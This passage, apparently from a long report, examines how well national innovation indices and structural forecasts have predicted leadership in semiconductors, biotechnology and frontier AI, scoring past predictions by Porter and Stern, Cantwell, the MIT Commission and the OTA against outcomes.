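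Part of this result follows from the method. Furman and Hayes sorted countries by a prediction calculated from their inputs, so the rising countries were bound to have rising inputs of some kind. But the method did not guarantee that the increase would be mostly in investment. That finding suggests that a forecaster should watch how fast a country's research staff and spending are growing more closely than its innovation policies. It also means that somebody has to forecast those inputs first. The sample can't establish how often countries catch up, because it excludes Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, whose records were too short.

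Jan Fagerberg and Martin Srholec tested a broader version of the idea in *National innovation systems, capabilities and economic development* (2008). They applied factor analysis, which groups indicators that rise and fall together and replaces each group with one composite, to 25 indicators for 115 countries between 1992 and 2004. The weights in each composite therefore came from the indicator data, without reference to any outcome. The analysis produced four composites: the development of the innovation system, the quality of governance, the type of political system and openness to the world economy. The first two were most strongly connected with economic development.

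This is good evidence that national systems can be measured in countries at very different levels of income. It is weaker evidence about the technological frontier, because a country can become rich by using other people's inventions well, as Freeman's definition allows.

### The American decline projected for 2005

Michael Porter and Scott Stern had already used the innovative capacity model to forecast a country's ranking in *The New Challenge to America's Prosperity* (1999), their report for the Council on Competitiveness, a Washington group of business, labour and academic leaders. According to IndustryWeek's *Researchers See U.S. Losing 'Top Innovator' Status*, their Innovation Index ranked the United States first in 1995, followed by Switzerland, Japan, Sweden and Germany. They projected that the United States would fall to third in 1999 and sixth in 2005 unless its policies changed.

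The worry had some basis. Issues in Science and Technology's *The New Competitive Landscape*, which previewed the index, noted that federal spending on basic research was shrinking as a share of GDP and that the number of American scientists and engineers had fallen in relative terms in the early 1990s. Japan and the Scandinavian countries, meanwhile, were increasing their commitments.

In *The Economic Case for Public Support of Science and Innovation* (2006), the economist Joshua Gans lists the patents per million people that each country actually received in 2005 next to an updated version of the index, so the two can be compared. The ranks below cover only the seventeen countries in the original model.

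| Country | Rank projected in 1999 for 2005 | Patents per million people, 2005 | Rank on patents | Rank on updated index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 237 | 1 | 4 |
| Finland | 2 | 137 | 3 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 134 | 4 | 5 |
| Denmark | 4 | 66 | 8 | 6 |
| Sweden | 5 | 125 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 6 | 222 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 7 | 109 | 6 | 7 |

Porter and Stern were right about Japan and Finland's rise but badly wrong about the United States and Denmark. American inventors have an advantage at their own patent office, but the United States would have ranked fifth even with half its figure. Four of the five countries that Porter and Stern expected to lead did so on patents, but predicting no change from the 1995 top five would have been equally accurate.

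The error about the United States probably came more from forecasting the inputs than from the weights. The updated index, which uses later data on national investment, ranks the United States first. Porter and Stern extended the trends of the early and mid-1990s for another decade, and those trends did not last. They also said that the decline would follow only if policies stayed the same. That condition is reasonable in a warning to politicians, but it makes the forecast hard to score, because any American recovery can count as a change of policy.

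Even with newer inputs, the model's predictions for individual countries could be far off. It predicted 21 patents per million people for South Korea, which received 90, and 121 for Denmark, which received 66. Gans defends the index as a more stable measure of a country's potential, and reads the Danish figure as performance below potential. That reading may help a government review its policies, but for a forecaster it explains an error after the fact. The South Korean error is especially worrying because the country was the sample's most dramatic case of catch-up.

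Porter and Stern's forecast of American decline fails when innovation is measured by patents, but looks quite good on a broad scoreboard. The European Commission's *European Innovation Scoreboard 2007* (2007) placed Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Germany and Britain ahead of the United States, which was therefore sixth at best. Britain ranked higher even though it had received only 52 patents per million people in 2005, less than a quarter of the American figure.

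Broad innovation rankings were poor predictors of China's position in AI, however. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research company, ranked 82 economies on their innovation in 2002–06 and forecast their positions for 2007–11. Scoop's *Japan is the world's most innovative country* reports that the company expected China to climb five places, to 54th. A list of future AI powers drawn from the top of that ranking would have left out China, which came second in AI.

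### Indices of national AI strength

Most AI country indices use weights chosen by experts. Stanford's AI Index group runs one of the best known, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Its 2024 edition compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars" that include research, the economy, infrastructure, policy and public opinion. The group rescales the indicators so they can be added together, and a panel of experts sets the weights, which users can change on the website. In the ranking for 2023, the United States scored 70 out of 100, China 40 and Britain 27.

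The private investment figures show that the choice of weights can change which country ranks higher. Suppose an index has two indicators, total investment and investment per person, each scaled so that the United States scores 100. China scores 8.5 on the total and 2 per person, while Britain scores 4 and 20. With equal weights, Britain has 12 points and China has 5. With 90 percent of the weight on the total, China has 8 and Britain has 6. China overtakes Britain when the weight on the total passes about 80 percent.

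Published rankings differ for such reasons. Singapore came tenth in Stanford's ranking for 2023 but third in the 2024 Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company. Neither rank helps much in forecasting the capability lag, because Singapore has no model near the frontier. Britain, under the ownership rule, and the United Arab Emirates, which Stanford ranked fifth, also have none. Both indices rank the United States first and China second. Below them, a high rank mostly reflects research, adoption or policy.

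The Vibrancy Tool is designed to describe national AI activity in general, so a forecaster should not use its total score to predict which countries can sustain frontier AI. The score includes public opinion, which has no obvious connection with the ability to train a frontier model. It also includes the number of notable models a country has produced, which is connected with that ability but is too close to the outcome to be much use in predicting it.

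The underlying data are also uneven. Prabhakar and colleagues chose not to combine national estimates of AI talent into one ranking because their sources define AI occupations differently. They are similarly cautious about compute, since companies rarely disclose how many chips they have or how fully they use them. Readers who see only an index reported to one decimal place may not notice these gaps.

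### Averages and bottlenecks

Most indices add up weighted scores, so a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. Suppose country A scores 0.9 on talent, 0.2 on compute, 0.7 on capital and 0.6 on firms, while country B scores 0.6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, puts B ahead, and so does a rule that counts only the lowest score. The last two columns show the effect of raising one of A's scores by 0.1.

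| Rule | A | B | A with more talent | A with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic mean describes an activity with bottlenecks poorly, because A's score rises as much from hiring more researchers as from buying more chips, even though its researchers already lack chips. The minimum fits a strict bottleneck. The geometric mean is a compromise. Under it, A could match B without more compute or talent, but only by raising its scores on capital and firms to about 0.85 each. The innovative capacity equation also multiplies its inputs, so it too allows some substitution.

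Frontier AI seems to lie between the two rules. Talent can replace some compute, because good researchers can find ways to train a model with less of it, but no amount of talent can train a model without chips. A sensible procedure is to set a minimum for each input, exclude any country that falls below one of them, and compare the rest by geometric mean.

Those levels are more useful when measured against what a country needs to stay within the twelve-month limit than against the American level. China has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022, so it scores 0.14 on a scale where the American level is 1. A strict minimum rule would then rank China below an imaginary country with a fifth of the American level of everything, even though China has met the limit. Measured against the requirement, China has had enough compute so far. The requirement will rise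 as frontier models use more computation, so a forecaster has to project it as well as each country's supply.

### Cause, effect and the number of cases

A country that is already successful tends to score well on the indicators that are supposed to explain its success. Inventive firms make their country richer, and a richer country can pay for more research. In AI, the laboratories with the best models attract investors and researchers, and can then afford more chips. Measuring inputs three years before the outcome, as Furman and colleagues did, rules out only the simplest form of this problem, because the country that leads now was often leading three years ago. A better test is whether an increase in an input came before a change in a country's position, and South Korea's R&D spending is a more convincing example than America's.

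The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. Fu and Qiao criticise work in this field as static and essentially correlational, and their contrast between China's railways and its AI firms supports that criticism. Weights estimated from the patents of seventeen rich democracies may not apply to Chinese AI at all.

The small number of countries is the hardest of these problems to fix. The 347 observations behind the innovative capacity estimates come from seventeen countries whose inputs change slowly, so they carry much less information than 347 independent cases would. For frontier AI, only two countries have met the twelve-month limit. Almost any set of weights on talent, compute, capital and firms will put the United States and China on top, so their success cannot show which weights are right. Scoring the lag in months for every country with a tested model would give a forecaster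 more information than pass or fail. But total GDP also ranks the United States and China first and second, so an index with dozens of indicators improves on it only by correctly predicting a change that GDP would not.

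## The record on semiconductors

Between 1980 and 2000, the lead in semiconductors passed from the United States to Japan and back, and South Korea and Taiwan grew from minor producers into major ones. A ranking by total GDP would not have predicted Japan's lead or the rise of South Korea and Taiwan. Many economists who wrote about the industry during this period argued from national structure, so their forecasts can be compared with the outcome.

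### Freeman's study of Japan

Freeman's 1987 book traced Japan's success to four features of its innovation system: the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the large company groups, the training of the workforce and the close link between research and production. According to *Systems of Innovation* (Soete, Verspagen and ter Weel, 2010), Freeman thought that Japanese policymakers had contributed significantly to the country's rapid catch-up by choosing strategic industries to build up.

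All four were plausibly connected to chipmaking. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, describe a government-backed project of 1976–79 in which Japanese chip firms pooled their research to avoid duplication. The firms also belonged to keiretsu, groups of allied companies that included a large bank. The bank's credit let them keep expanding in a slump, which American firms could not match. Training and close contact between laboratory and factory should help engineers raise the yield, the share of usable chips in each batch.

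An explanation of how a country caught up becomes a forecast only if the same features will also suit whatever the industry makes next. Soete and colleagues present the book mainly as an account of catch-up, but the economist John Cantwell took it further. In 1992 he cited it on how policy had helped secure Japan's leadership in a new technological era, then made his own forecast that the leadership would last. He also attributes an outlook to Freeman, but on chemicals, where Freeman had discussed in 1990 whether Japanese firms would speed up further. It seems fairest to score Freeman on an implied prediction that a country with those four features should keep doing well in chips.

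### Memory chips and the American warnings

Japan's advance came mainly in one product, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores the data a computer is working on. Each new generation of DRAM held four times as much as the last. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) gives the highest market share that each country's firms reached in each generation. K stands for roughly a thousand bits and M for roughly a million.

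| DRAM generation | 1K | 4K | 16K | 64K | 256K | 1M | 4M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese firms | 5% | 17% | 41% | 71% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| American firms | 95% | 83% | 59% | 29% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

American firms began to lose their dominance in DRAM with the 16K chip, which appeared in 1976. A recession had delayed their investment, and the three leading producers ran into manufacturing problems. For the 64K chip, Japanese firms chose a conservative design and scaled up a process they already knew, while American firms tried new designs and new processes at once and fell behind. Japanese chips also had fewer defects, probably a tenth to a half of the American rate. After prices collapsed in 1985, only two of the American firms that sold chips on the open market still made DRAM: Micron, in Idaho, and Texas Instruments, which made its DRAM in Japan.

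Some of this was luck. In the early 1970s nearly half of the integrated circuits sold in Japan went into desktop calculators. Portable products need to save power, so Japanese firms learned to make a low-power type of circuit called CMOS. American firms preferred NMOS, which was then cheaper. By 1983–84 CMOS had become cheaper, and much of the American firms' experience was obsolete. A forecaster using Freeman's four features would have had no reason to look at calculators.

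The American warnings came after most of the damage. The best known is the 1989 report of the MIT Commission on Industrial Productivity, which Langlois and Steinmueller quote in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*. The commission found the industry's traditional structure "inappropriate for meeting the challenge" from "much stronger and better-organized" Japanese competitors. It called the independent chip firms "too fragmented" and recommended consolidation. Charles Ferguson, and separately Richard Florida and Martin Kenney, argued that Americans had too much faith in Silicon Valley and that only imitating Japan's keiretsu would help. *Japan's role in a post-Fordist age* (1989) went beyond chips and examined "Fujitsuism", named after the electronics company, as a possible basis for sustained economic growth. By 1993, Ferguson had essentially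 abandoned his view.

The commission had identified a real weakness. Langlois and Steinmueller agree that American chip firms made below-average profits and had no parent company to fund them, so they cut investment in every downturn. Many analysts also believed that a country had to make DRAM to stay good at making any chip, because firms perfected new processes on memory chips. If that had been true, the loss of DRAM would have brought down the rest of the industry.

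### Three views from 1992

In 1992 the US National Research Council published a volume on Japan's technological capability whose contributors disagreed about what would happen next. Cantwell (1992) made the most explicit forecast, in *Japan's Industrial Competitiveness and the Technological Capabilities of the Leading Japanese Firms*. He drew on the idea, associated with Freeman and Carlota Perez, that technology develops in long eras, or "paradigms", each built on shared scientific principles and ways of organising work. Countries seldom change places within a paradigm, because firms build on what they already know, but they do when a new paradigm arrives and the old leader's institutions no longer fit. On this view the United States had led the age of mass production, and Japan was leading the age of microelectronics and flexible, computer-linked factories.

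Cantwell supported this with patents. For each field he calculated Japan's revealed technological advantage (RTA):

RTA = Japan's share of patents in the field ÷ Japan's share of patents in all fields

A country's revealed technological advantage (RTA) in a field is its share of patents in that field divided by its share of all patents. If Japanese inventors held 20 percent of all patents and 30 percent of those in photography, Japan's RTA in photography would be 1.5. Cantwell compared Japan's RTA in 33 fields in 1963–68 with the growth of total patenting in each field up to 1981–86, and found a statistically strong relationship. Japan had specialised early in the fields that later grew fastest, including office equipment, radio and television, and photography.

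His forecast is easier to check than most in this literature. He concluded that Japan would probably keep its faster pace of technological change for as long as the paradigm lasted, and that the paradigm would become more established in the near future rather than reverse. He thought American institutions were partly "locked into" an earlier era, and that policy changes alone were unlikely to bring American industry up to the Japanese rate. The national features he considered suited to the new era included broad training, cooperation between firms, and closer integration of research, production and marketing within each firm.

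Richard Nelson (1992), whose comparison of fifteen countries appeared the following year, took a different view in the same volume. In *Policy Implications of Japan's Growing Technological Capabilities*, he argued that the rich countries were converging. Open trade had made the size of the home market less important, and other countries now matched American investment in research and in educating scientists and engineers. He did not expect gaps like those after the Second World War to open again. He thought the United States was very unlikely to regain such a lead, and he doubted that Japan could establish and hold one.

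The volume also contained useful evidence that neither of them used in this way. Kodama (1992), in *Japan's Unique Capability to Innovate*, reports a 1986 survey in which *Fortune* asked ten experts in each of four fields to score countries' research and development out of ten. For computers, chips and factory automation, the experts gave the United States 9.9 and Japan 7.3. They put Japan ahead only in optoelectronics, by 9.5 to 7.8. American firms had just abandoned most of the DRAM market, so scores based on memory chip sales would have been very different. The field was broader than chips, but the experts' view of research was a better guide to the 1990s than the sales figures.

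### The American recovery

The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu* gives world market shares from a 1998 article by Jeffrey Macher, David Mowery and David Hodges of the University of California, Berkeley. American firms had almost 62 percent of the market in 1980. Japanese firms took the lead in the mid-1980s, and the American share reached its low of 37 percent in 1989, the year of the MIT report. American firms were ahead again by 1993, and in 1997 they had more than 50 percent, compared with 29 percent for Japanese firms. The US share was still about half in 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body.

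The decline was probably less severe than the shares suggest. IBM and AT&T made chips for their own products, and sales figures usually left these out, even though IBM was one of the largest chipmakers in the world. Bown and Wang's lists of the ten largest chip companies by revenue take the story further:

| Year | United States | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
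| 1990 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2000 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2010 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The lists do not consistently count companies that design chips for their own products, since the 2020 list includes Apple but the 1980 list omits IBM. Even so, Japan's fall from five companies to none is hard to reconcile with a lasting structural advantage.

Langlois and Steinmueller explain the recovery by three changes. First, American firms became better at manufacturing, partly by copying Japanese quality control. Their average yield rose from 60 percent in 1986 to 84 percent in 1991, while the Japanese average rose from 75 to 93 percent, so the gap narrowed from 15 percentage points to 9. Second, American firms specialised more, and some designed chips without owning a factory and paid companies abroad to make them. The third and most important change was that demand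 moved towards the products American firms were already good at.

Those products were microprocessors and other chips whose value lies mainly in the design. Computers accounted for 40 percent of the integrated circuits sold on the open market in 1989 and 50 percent in 1996, while the share going to consumer electronics and cars fell from 28 to 23 percent. Sales of microprocessors grew much faster than sales of memory. By 1996 American companies made 72 percent of the world's microprocessors and related chips, and Japanese companies made 21 percent. American firms learned to make good CMOS circuits by producing logic chips and specialised memory, which disproved the fear that firms could not master new processes without DRAM.

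The fragmented structure that had worried the MIT commission helped with this change. Many independent firms could try different designs and change suppliers and customers quickly. Far more chip companies were founded in the mid-1980s, the industry's worst years, than in any earlier period, and most of them did custom design. This was already visible before the commission reported. A forecaster who had followed Ergas and counted the firms able to experiment would have been more optimistic than one who looked at DRAM sales.

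However, one company, Intel, was responsible for much of the gain. It made 43 percent of the world's microprocessors and related chips in 1996, and in 1998 it earned more revenue from chips than the next three companies combined. Its main competitors in microprocessors were also American, so the United States might have done well without it, but the recovery would have looked smaller. No national indicator could have predicted Intel's decisions in the late 1980s to stop licensing its designs to rivals and to introduce new products faster.

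Langlois and Steinmueller do not list government policy among their three changes. They think luck mattered at least as much as strategy, and argue that policies often have very different effects from those intended. Macher, Mowery and Hodges, according to the Wilson Quarterly, credited the firms' move into logic chips and microprocessors, along with better products and manufacturing. In *America's Industrial Resurgence*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Mowery gave more weight to general policies than to support for the chip industry. He considered stable monetary and fiscal policy essential to better performance, and noted that telecommunications deregulation and cheap imported computer parts had enlarged the market for American chips and software. He also found that features the MIT commission had criticised, such as the entry of new chip firms and pressure from shareholders,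 had helped American industry adapt.

The two main chip policies had less certain effects. The US Defense Department gave SEMATECH, a research consortium of 14 American chip firms, $100 million a year for five years from 1988. Bown and Wang describe the reviews of its performance as mixed. Under a 1986 trade agreement, Japan limited its chip exports and promised American firms a fifth of its market by 1992. The agreement stabilised prices, as American firms had wanted, but higher prices also made it profitable for Korean and Taiwanese companies to enter. Policy had probably mattered more a generation earlier. The US government bought every integrated circuit sold in the country in 1962 and still bought 55 percent in 1965, and these purchases helped create the design skills the industry later relied on.

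Cantwell had defined the existing paradigm by microelectronics and computerised systems, and microprocessors belong to both, so it would be hard for him to argue that the personal computer had started a new paradigm to which his forecast no longer applied. Posen (2001), in *Japan*, warns against explaining failures after the fact in this way. He criticises people who say that Japan performed badly because its innovation system had become inappropriate, when their only evidence that it was inappropriate is that Japan performed badly. Japan's innovation system, he adds, hardly changed between its best years and its slump, and the American system changed little between the 1980s and the 1990s, when its results improved dramatically. Posen is writing about whole economies, but the point applies to chips. The American industry's small, independent firms were a handicap in DRAM and an advantage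 in microprocessors. Forecasting from structure therefore also requires predicting which product will matter, and the forecasters of 1989 and 1992 mostly assumed that it would be the current one.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korean firms entered the semiconductor industry by making memory chips, as Japanese firms had, and did much to end Japan's dominance in memory. By 1995 Samsung was the world's largest seller of DRAM. Langlois and Steinmueller's sales figures imply that Samsung, Hyundai and LG together had 32 percent of the open market that year and 36 percent in 1996, while the five largest Japanese producers had a little over 40 percent in both years. World DRAM sales fell by almost two-fifths in 1996, so Japanese firms were sharing a much smaller market.

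The economics of memory seemed to favour whoever was already ahead. Bown and Wang cite a study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, which found that the cost of making a DRAM chip fell by 20 percent each time accumulated output doubled. In symbols, if Q is the number of chips made so far,

cost(Q) = cost(1) × Q^(−0.32).

First Japan and then South Korea overtook the leading chipmakers, even though the leaders' experience was a good reason to expect them to stay ahead. If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a firm that has made eight times as many chips as its rival should have about half the unit cost, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. But each new generation of chips gave newcomers another chance, especially those willing to invest while the established firms were cutting back.

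South Korea had several of the features that Freeman had described in Japan. Its chaebol were conglomerates much like the keiretsu, the government gave Samsung and Hyundai subsidised credit, and Samsung licensed some of its technology from Micron in the early 1980s. Anyone who treated Freeman's account as a general guide to mass-producing memory could have picked South Korea as a promising candidate. That is the best result for his approach in this industry, although it depends on applying his account to a country and a product that he is not known to have named.

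Taiwan took a different route in 1987, when its government provided $100 million to help the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) build a factory to make chips designed by other companies, including Philips. TSMC was the first specialist contract chipmaker, or foundry. The arrangement worked because design software and manufacturing processes were becoming standardized, so the company that made a chip no longer had to design it. From 1995 a stronger international agreement on intellectual property also reduced the risk that a foundry would leak one customer's designs to another. By 2010 TSMC was the third-largest chip company in the world.

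This outcome contradicted the structural forecasts more directly than the American recovery did. The MIT commission had wanted the industry to consolidate, and Cantwell had expected firms to succeed by integrating research and production. Instead, the industry divided design and production between companies on different continents. In 2020, four of the ten largest chip companies (Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple) designed chips without owning factories to make them.

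None of these forecasters predicted the foundry. Okimoto, in *The Japanese Challenge in High Technology*, came closest to anticipating the newcomers. Writing in the 1980s, he described comparative advantage as shifting to the newly industrialising states and warned that Japan could no longer rely on the advantages of being a latecomer. He was right about the direction, but only in very general terms. Nelson's 1993 comparison includes chapters on South Korea and Taiwan, but by then TSMC was six years old and Samsung was already a major memory producer, so even an optimistic chapter would have forecast only how far they would go in an industry they had already entered. In 2005, the innovative capacity index still badly underestimated South Korea.

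### China's attempt to catch up

China is the next test case, and part of the result is not yet known. None of the ten largest chip companies in 2020 was Chinese. That year Dieter Ernst, an economist who has long studied Asia's electronics industries, estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would need at least a decade to catch up with TSMC.

The simplest way to track the gap is to compare when the two companies reached the same generation of manufacturing process. The industry labels these generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means more densely packed transistors. SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres at the end of 2019, about four years after TSMC began making comparable chips. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone containing a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, five years after TSMC began volume production at that level. SMIC improved its process again for a Huawei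 phone chip of late 2025, but its transistors were still less densely packed than those TSMC had been making since 2020. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometres.

SMIC had therefore advanced by more than one generation without narrowing the gap, and by the end of 2025 it was more than five years behind. Ernst's estimate looks sound so far, but it was fairly safe. "At least a decade" sets no upper limit, so only an unexpectedly fast catch-up before 2030 could prove it wrong. The result is also weak evidence about China's own innovation system, because export controls kept SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC can make chips at 7 nanometres without those machines, but these dates don't show how many it can make or at what cost.

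### The predictions and their outcomes

Macher, Mowery and Hodges also made their own forecast in 1998. They warned that the American recovery might not last, because the large corporate laboratories had turned away from long-term research while Hitachi and other foreign rivals still did a good deal of it. The table includes this forecast.

| Date | Author | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
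| 1980s | Okimoto | Advantage is shifting to newly industrialising states | Samsung led in DRAM by 1995, and TSMC ranked third among chip companies by 2010 | Right, but very general |
| 1987 | Freeman | MITI, company groups, training and research–production links explain Japan's success (implied: it should continue) | Japan lost the overall lead by 1993; South Korea succeeded in memory with some of the same features | Wrong for Japan, partly right about the mechanism |
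| 1988–90 | Ferguson; Florida and Kenney | Only imitating the keiretsu would improve the US industry | The industry recovered with many independent, specialised firms | Wrong |
| 1989 | MIT Commission | The US industry is too fragmented to meet Japanese competition | US share rose from 37% in 1989 to over 50% in 1997 | Wrong |
| 1992 | Cantwell | Japan will keep its faster pace while the microelectronics paradigm lasts | The United States led again by 1993, largely through microprocessors | Wrong for chips, unless the paradigm changed |
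| 1992 | Nelson | Japan will not hold a large lead, and the United States will not regain one | Japan's lead ended; US firms made 72% of microprocessors and related chips in 1996 | Right about Japan, too cautious about the United States in this industry |
| 1998 | Macher, Mowery and Hodges | The US recovery may not last, because long-term research is weakening | Seven of the ten largest chip companies were American in 2020 | Not borne out by 2020 |
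| 2020 | Ernst | SMIC needs at least a decade to close its gap with TSMC | SMIC was more than five years behind at the end of 2025 | On course, open until 2030 |

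## The record on biotechnology

Most forecasters who wrote about semiconductors argued from the strengths of one or two countries. *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress, was more systematic. It compared six countries on ten national factors, sorted the factors by importance and ranked the five likely competitors of the United States, and enough time has passed to check that ranking against what happened.

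### Ten factors and a ranking

OTA used "biotechnology" to mean three new techniques. Recombinant DNA moves genes from one organism into another. Cell fusion lets scientists produce large amounts of a single antibody. Bioprocessing involves growing cells and purifying their products on an industrial scale. At the end of 1983, companies were selling only a few products that depended on these techniques, such as human insulin, diagnostic kits and animal vaccines. Market shares would therefore have been a poor guide to the future, so OTA based its forecast on the structure of each country's innovation system.

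According to the report's *Summary*, the staff first looked at which firms in each country were working on biotechnology. They then put the ten factors into three tiers and assessed each one in each country.

| Importance | Factors |
|---|---|
| Most | Finance and tax incentives for firms; government funding of basic and applied research; trained personnel |
| Moderate | Health, safety and environmental regulation; intellectual property law; links between universities and industry |
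| Least | Antitrust law; international technology transfer, investment and trade; government targeting of biotechnology; public perception |

Finally, they adjusted the result for each country's history of turning research into products, its natural resources and its attitude to risk. OTA suggested in a footnote to its *Framework for Analysis* that the same method could help with other emerging technologies, but warned that the factors might differ in importance.

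OTA put the United States first but did not think its lead was safe. It expected Japan to be the strongest competitor, followed by West Germany, Britain, Switzerland and France. Japan had long experience of fermentation, more bioprocess engineers than the United States and a government that had made biotechnology a priority. OTA thought production engineering might matter as much as genetics and immunology over the next decade, and it worried that the US government was neglecting production. In 1983 the government spent $511 million on basic research in biotechnology and only $6.4 million on general production problems. Japan had done well in semiconductors by quickly applying other countries' research, and OTA concluded that Japan could well win a bigger share of the biotechnology market than the United States.

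The three most important factors do not easily explain why Japan tops the list. OTA's *Country Summaries* put all Japanese venture capital investment at no more than $84 million, whereas 23 American biotechnology start-ups raised about $450 million between March and July 1983. Established Japanese firms could borrow cheaply from banks, and OTA ranked Japan second for finance overall, but the country's basic biology was weak and its companies were short of molecular biologists and immunologists. Britain had strong basic research and enough of both kinds of specialist, yet OTA placed it third, mainly because British industry had a history of commercialising science slowly. The final adjustments therefore seem to have influenced the ranking a good deal, although OTA never stated how much they should count.

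### How well the ranking did

In *The Quantity And Quality Of Worldwide New Drug Introductions, 1982–2003*, Grabowski and Wang (2006) counted new drugs by the home country of the company that first launched each one. The table uses their figures for 1993–2003, which provide a fair test for about the year 2000. A first-in-class drug is the first of its therapeutic type, whether or not its makers used biotechnology. Countries with equal totals share the average of their ranks.

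| Country | Rank expected in 1984 | Biotechnology drugs | Rank | First-in-class drugs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 4½ |
| Germany | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 4½ | 7 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| France | 5 | 3 | 4½ | 3 | 4½ |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

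ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries. For biotechnology drugs the differences are 0, −1, −1½, 2 and ½, and their squares add up to 7.5. With five countries,

ρ = 1 − (6 × 7.5) / (5 × 24) = 0.625.

An exact correction for the tie lowers this to 0.62. For first-in-class drugs, the squared rank differences add up to 23.5, giving a correlation of about −0.2. The count of all biotechnology drugs is closer to what OTA was forecasting, but the first-in-class count shows that Japan's rank depended on including drugs regardless of originality.

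More recent figures give a similar result. Between 2013 and 2021, 341 new drugs won approval from at least two of the American, European and Japanese regulators. With credit for shared drugs split between countries, Japan originated 33.5 of them, Switzerland 23.5, Britain 17 and Germany 16, with France further behind. That order has a correlation of 0.6 with OTA's ranking, although these counts include conventional drugs. Japan's count fell from 18 in 2013–15 to 7.5 in 2019–21, by which time Switzerland had overtaken it.

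A correlation of 0.6 across only five countries is weak evidence. There are 120 ways to rank five countries, and a ranking picked at random would match the biotechnology drugs of 1993–2003 at least as well as OTA's about 15 percent of the time. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, OTA's ranking would have had to be perfect or have only one pair of adjacent ranks swapped. The later figures are not an independent second test, because many of the same companies produced the drugs in both periods.

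Ranks also leave out the distance between countries, where OTA made its larger mistake. American companies launched 37 biotechnology drugs in 1993–2003, while Japanese companies launched nine. Even nine may overstate Japan's contribution, since a Japanese company that bought the rights to a foreign invention and launched it first would get the credit. *Approval of new biopharmaceuticals 1999–2006* instead identifies the companies that licensed out 65 new biological drugs. Of these licensors, 42 were American, 21 were European and 2 were Japanese. OTA was right that Japan would launch more biotechnology drugs than any single European country, but these figures don't support its suggestion that Japan might overtake the United States.

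OTA underrated Switzerland on every measure. Part of the reason may be that Swiss companies could buy what their country lacked, and OTA had put international investment in its lowest tier of factors. In 1990 Hoffmann-La Roche, based in Basel, announced that it would buy a majority of Genentech, the Californian company that was first to exploit recombinant DNA. Under the ownership rule this report uses for AI models, Genentech's later drugs count as Swiss.

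### Why Japan fell short and the United States kept its lead

The two countries differ most clearly in where their drugs originated. Kneller (2010), in *The importance of new companies for drug discovery*, traced the origins of 252 drugs. Xconomy's *Which Countries Excel in Creating New Drugs?* (2014) gives his results for drugs that the US regulator approved between 1998 and 2007. American companies produced 118 of them, and about 61 percent of those came from universities or small biotechnology firms. The share was about 25 percent for Europe's 98 drugs and under 20 percent for Japan's 23. Without drugs from universities and small firms, the United States would have had about 46 and Europe about 73. The American lead therefore came from moving laboratory research into start-ups, not from stronger established drug companies.

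Japan had almost no such route, and OTA had described most of the obstacles in 1984. Very few investors would back a new company. Only 111 Japanese companies traded over the counter, and the finance ministry's standards made it hard for young companies to join them. University departments that did basic research on recombinant DNA prided themselves on their independence from industry. Scientists seldom changed companies, and companies kept their work secret.

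Large firms quickly filled the gap by retraining their own staff. In 1981 no more than ten Japanese companies had more than ten researchers working on recombinant DNA. A year later, 52 of the 60 leading companies in a survey had at least ten. OTA saw this as a strength, and it probably was one for catching up with a known technique. But it also meant that established companies chose nearly all of the projects, so a scientist with an idea they disliked had few other places to take it.

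In 2001 the Japanese government tried to change this with a plan for 1,000 university start-ups, and the number of new companies rose considerably. Okuyama (2023), in *Strengthening the Competitiveness of Japan's Pharmaceutical Industry*, looked for the effect in drugs that the US regulator approved between 2017 and 2022. Companies founded since 1990 had created roughly half of the American drugs and a third of the European ones, but all the Japanese drugs came from companies founded before 1980. A new drug takes about ten years to develop, so some of the start-ups may have needed longer, but the earliest had already had about twenty years by 2022.

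The way Japan paid for medicines also mattered, though OTA's ten factors did not directly cover it. *How Japan Squandered Its Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, draws on the work of Michael Reich, who argued that Japan's drug industry grew up in a heavily regulated home market shaped by health policy. The industry ministry, whose export planning is prominent in accounts of Japanese chipmaking, had little influence on it. As a result, many Japanese drugs sold only at home. Japanese companies launched 125 new drugs in 1982–92 and American companies launched 120, but only 12 of the Japanese drugs reached at least four of the seven largest rich economies, compared with 66 of the American ones.

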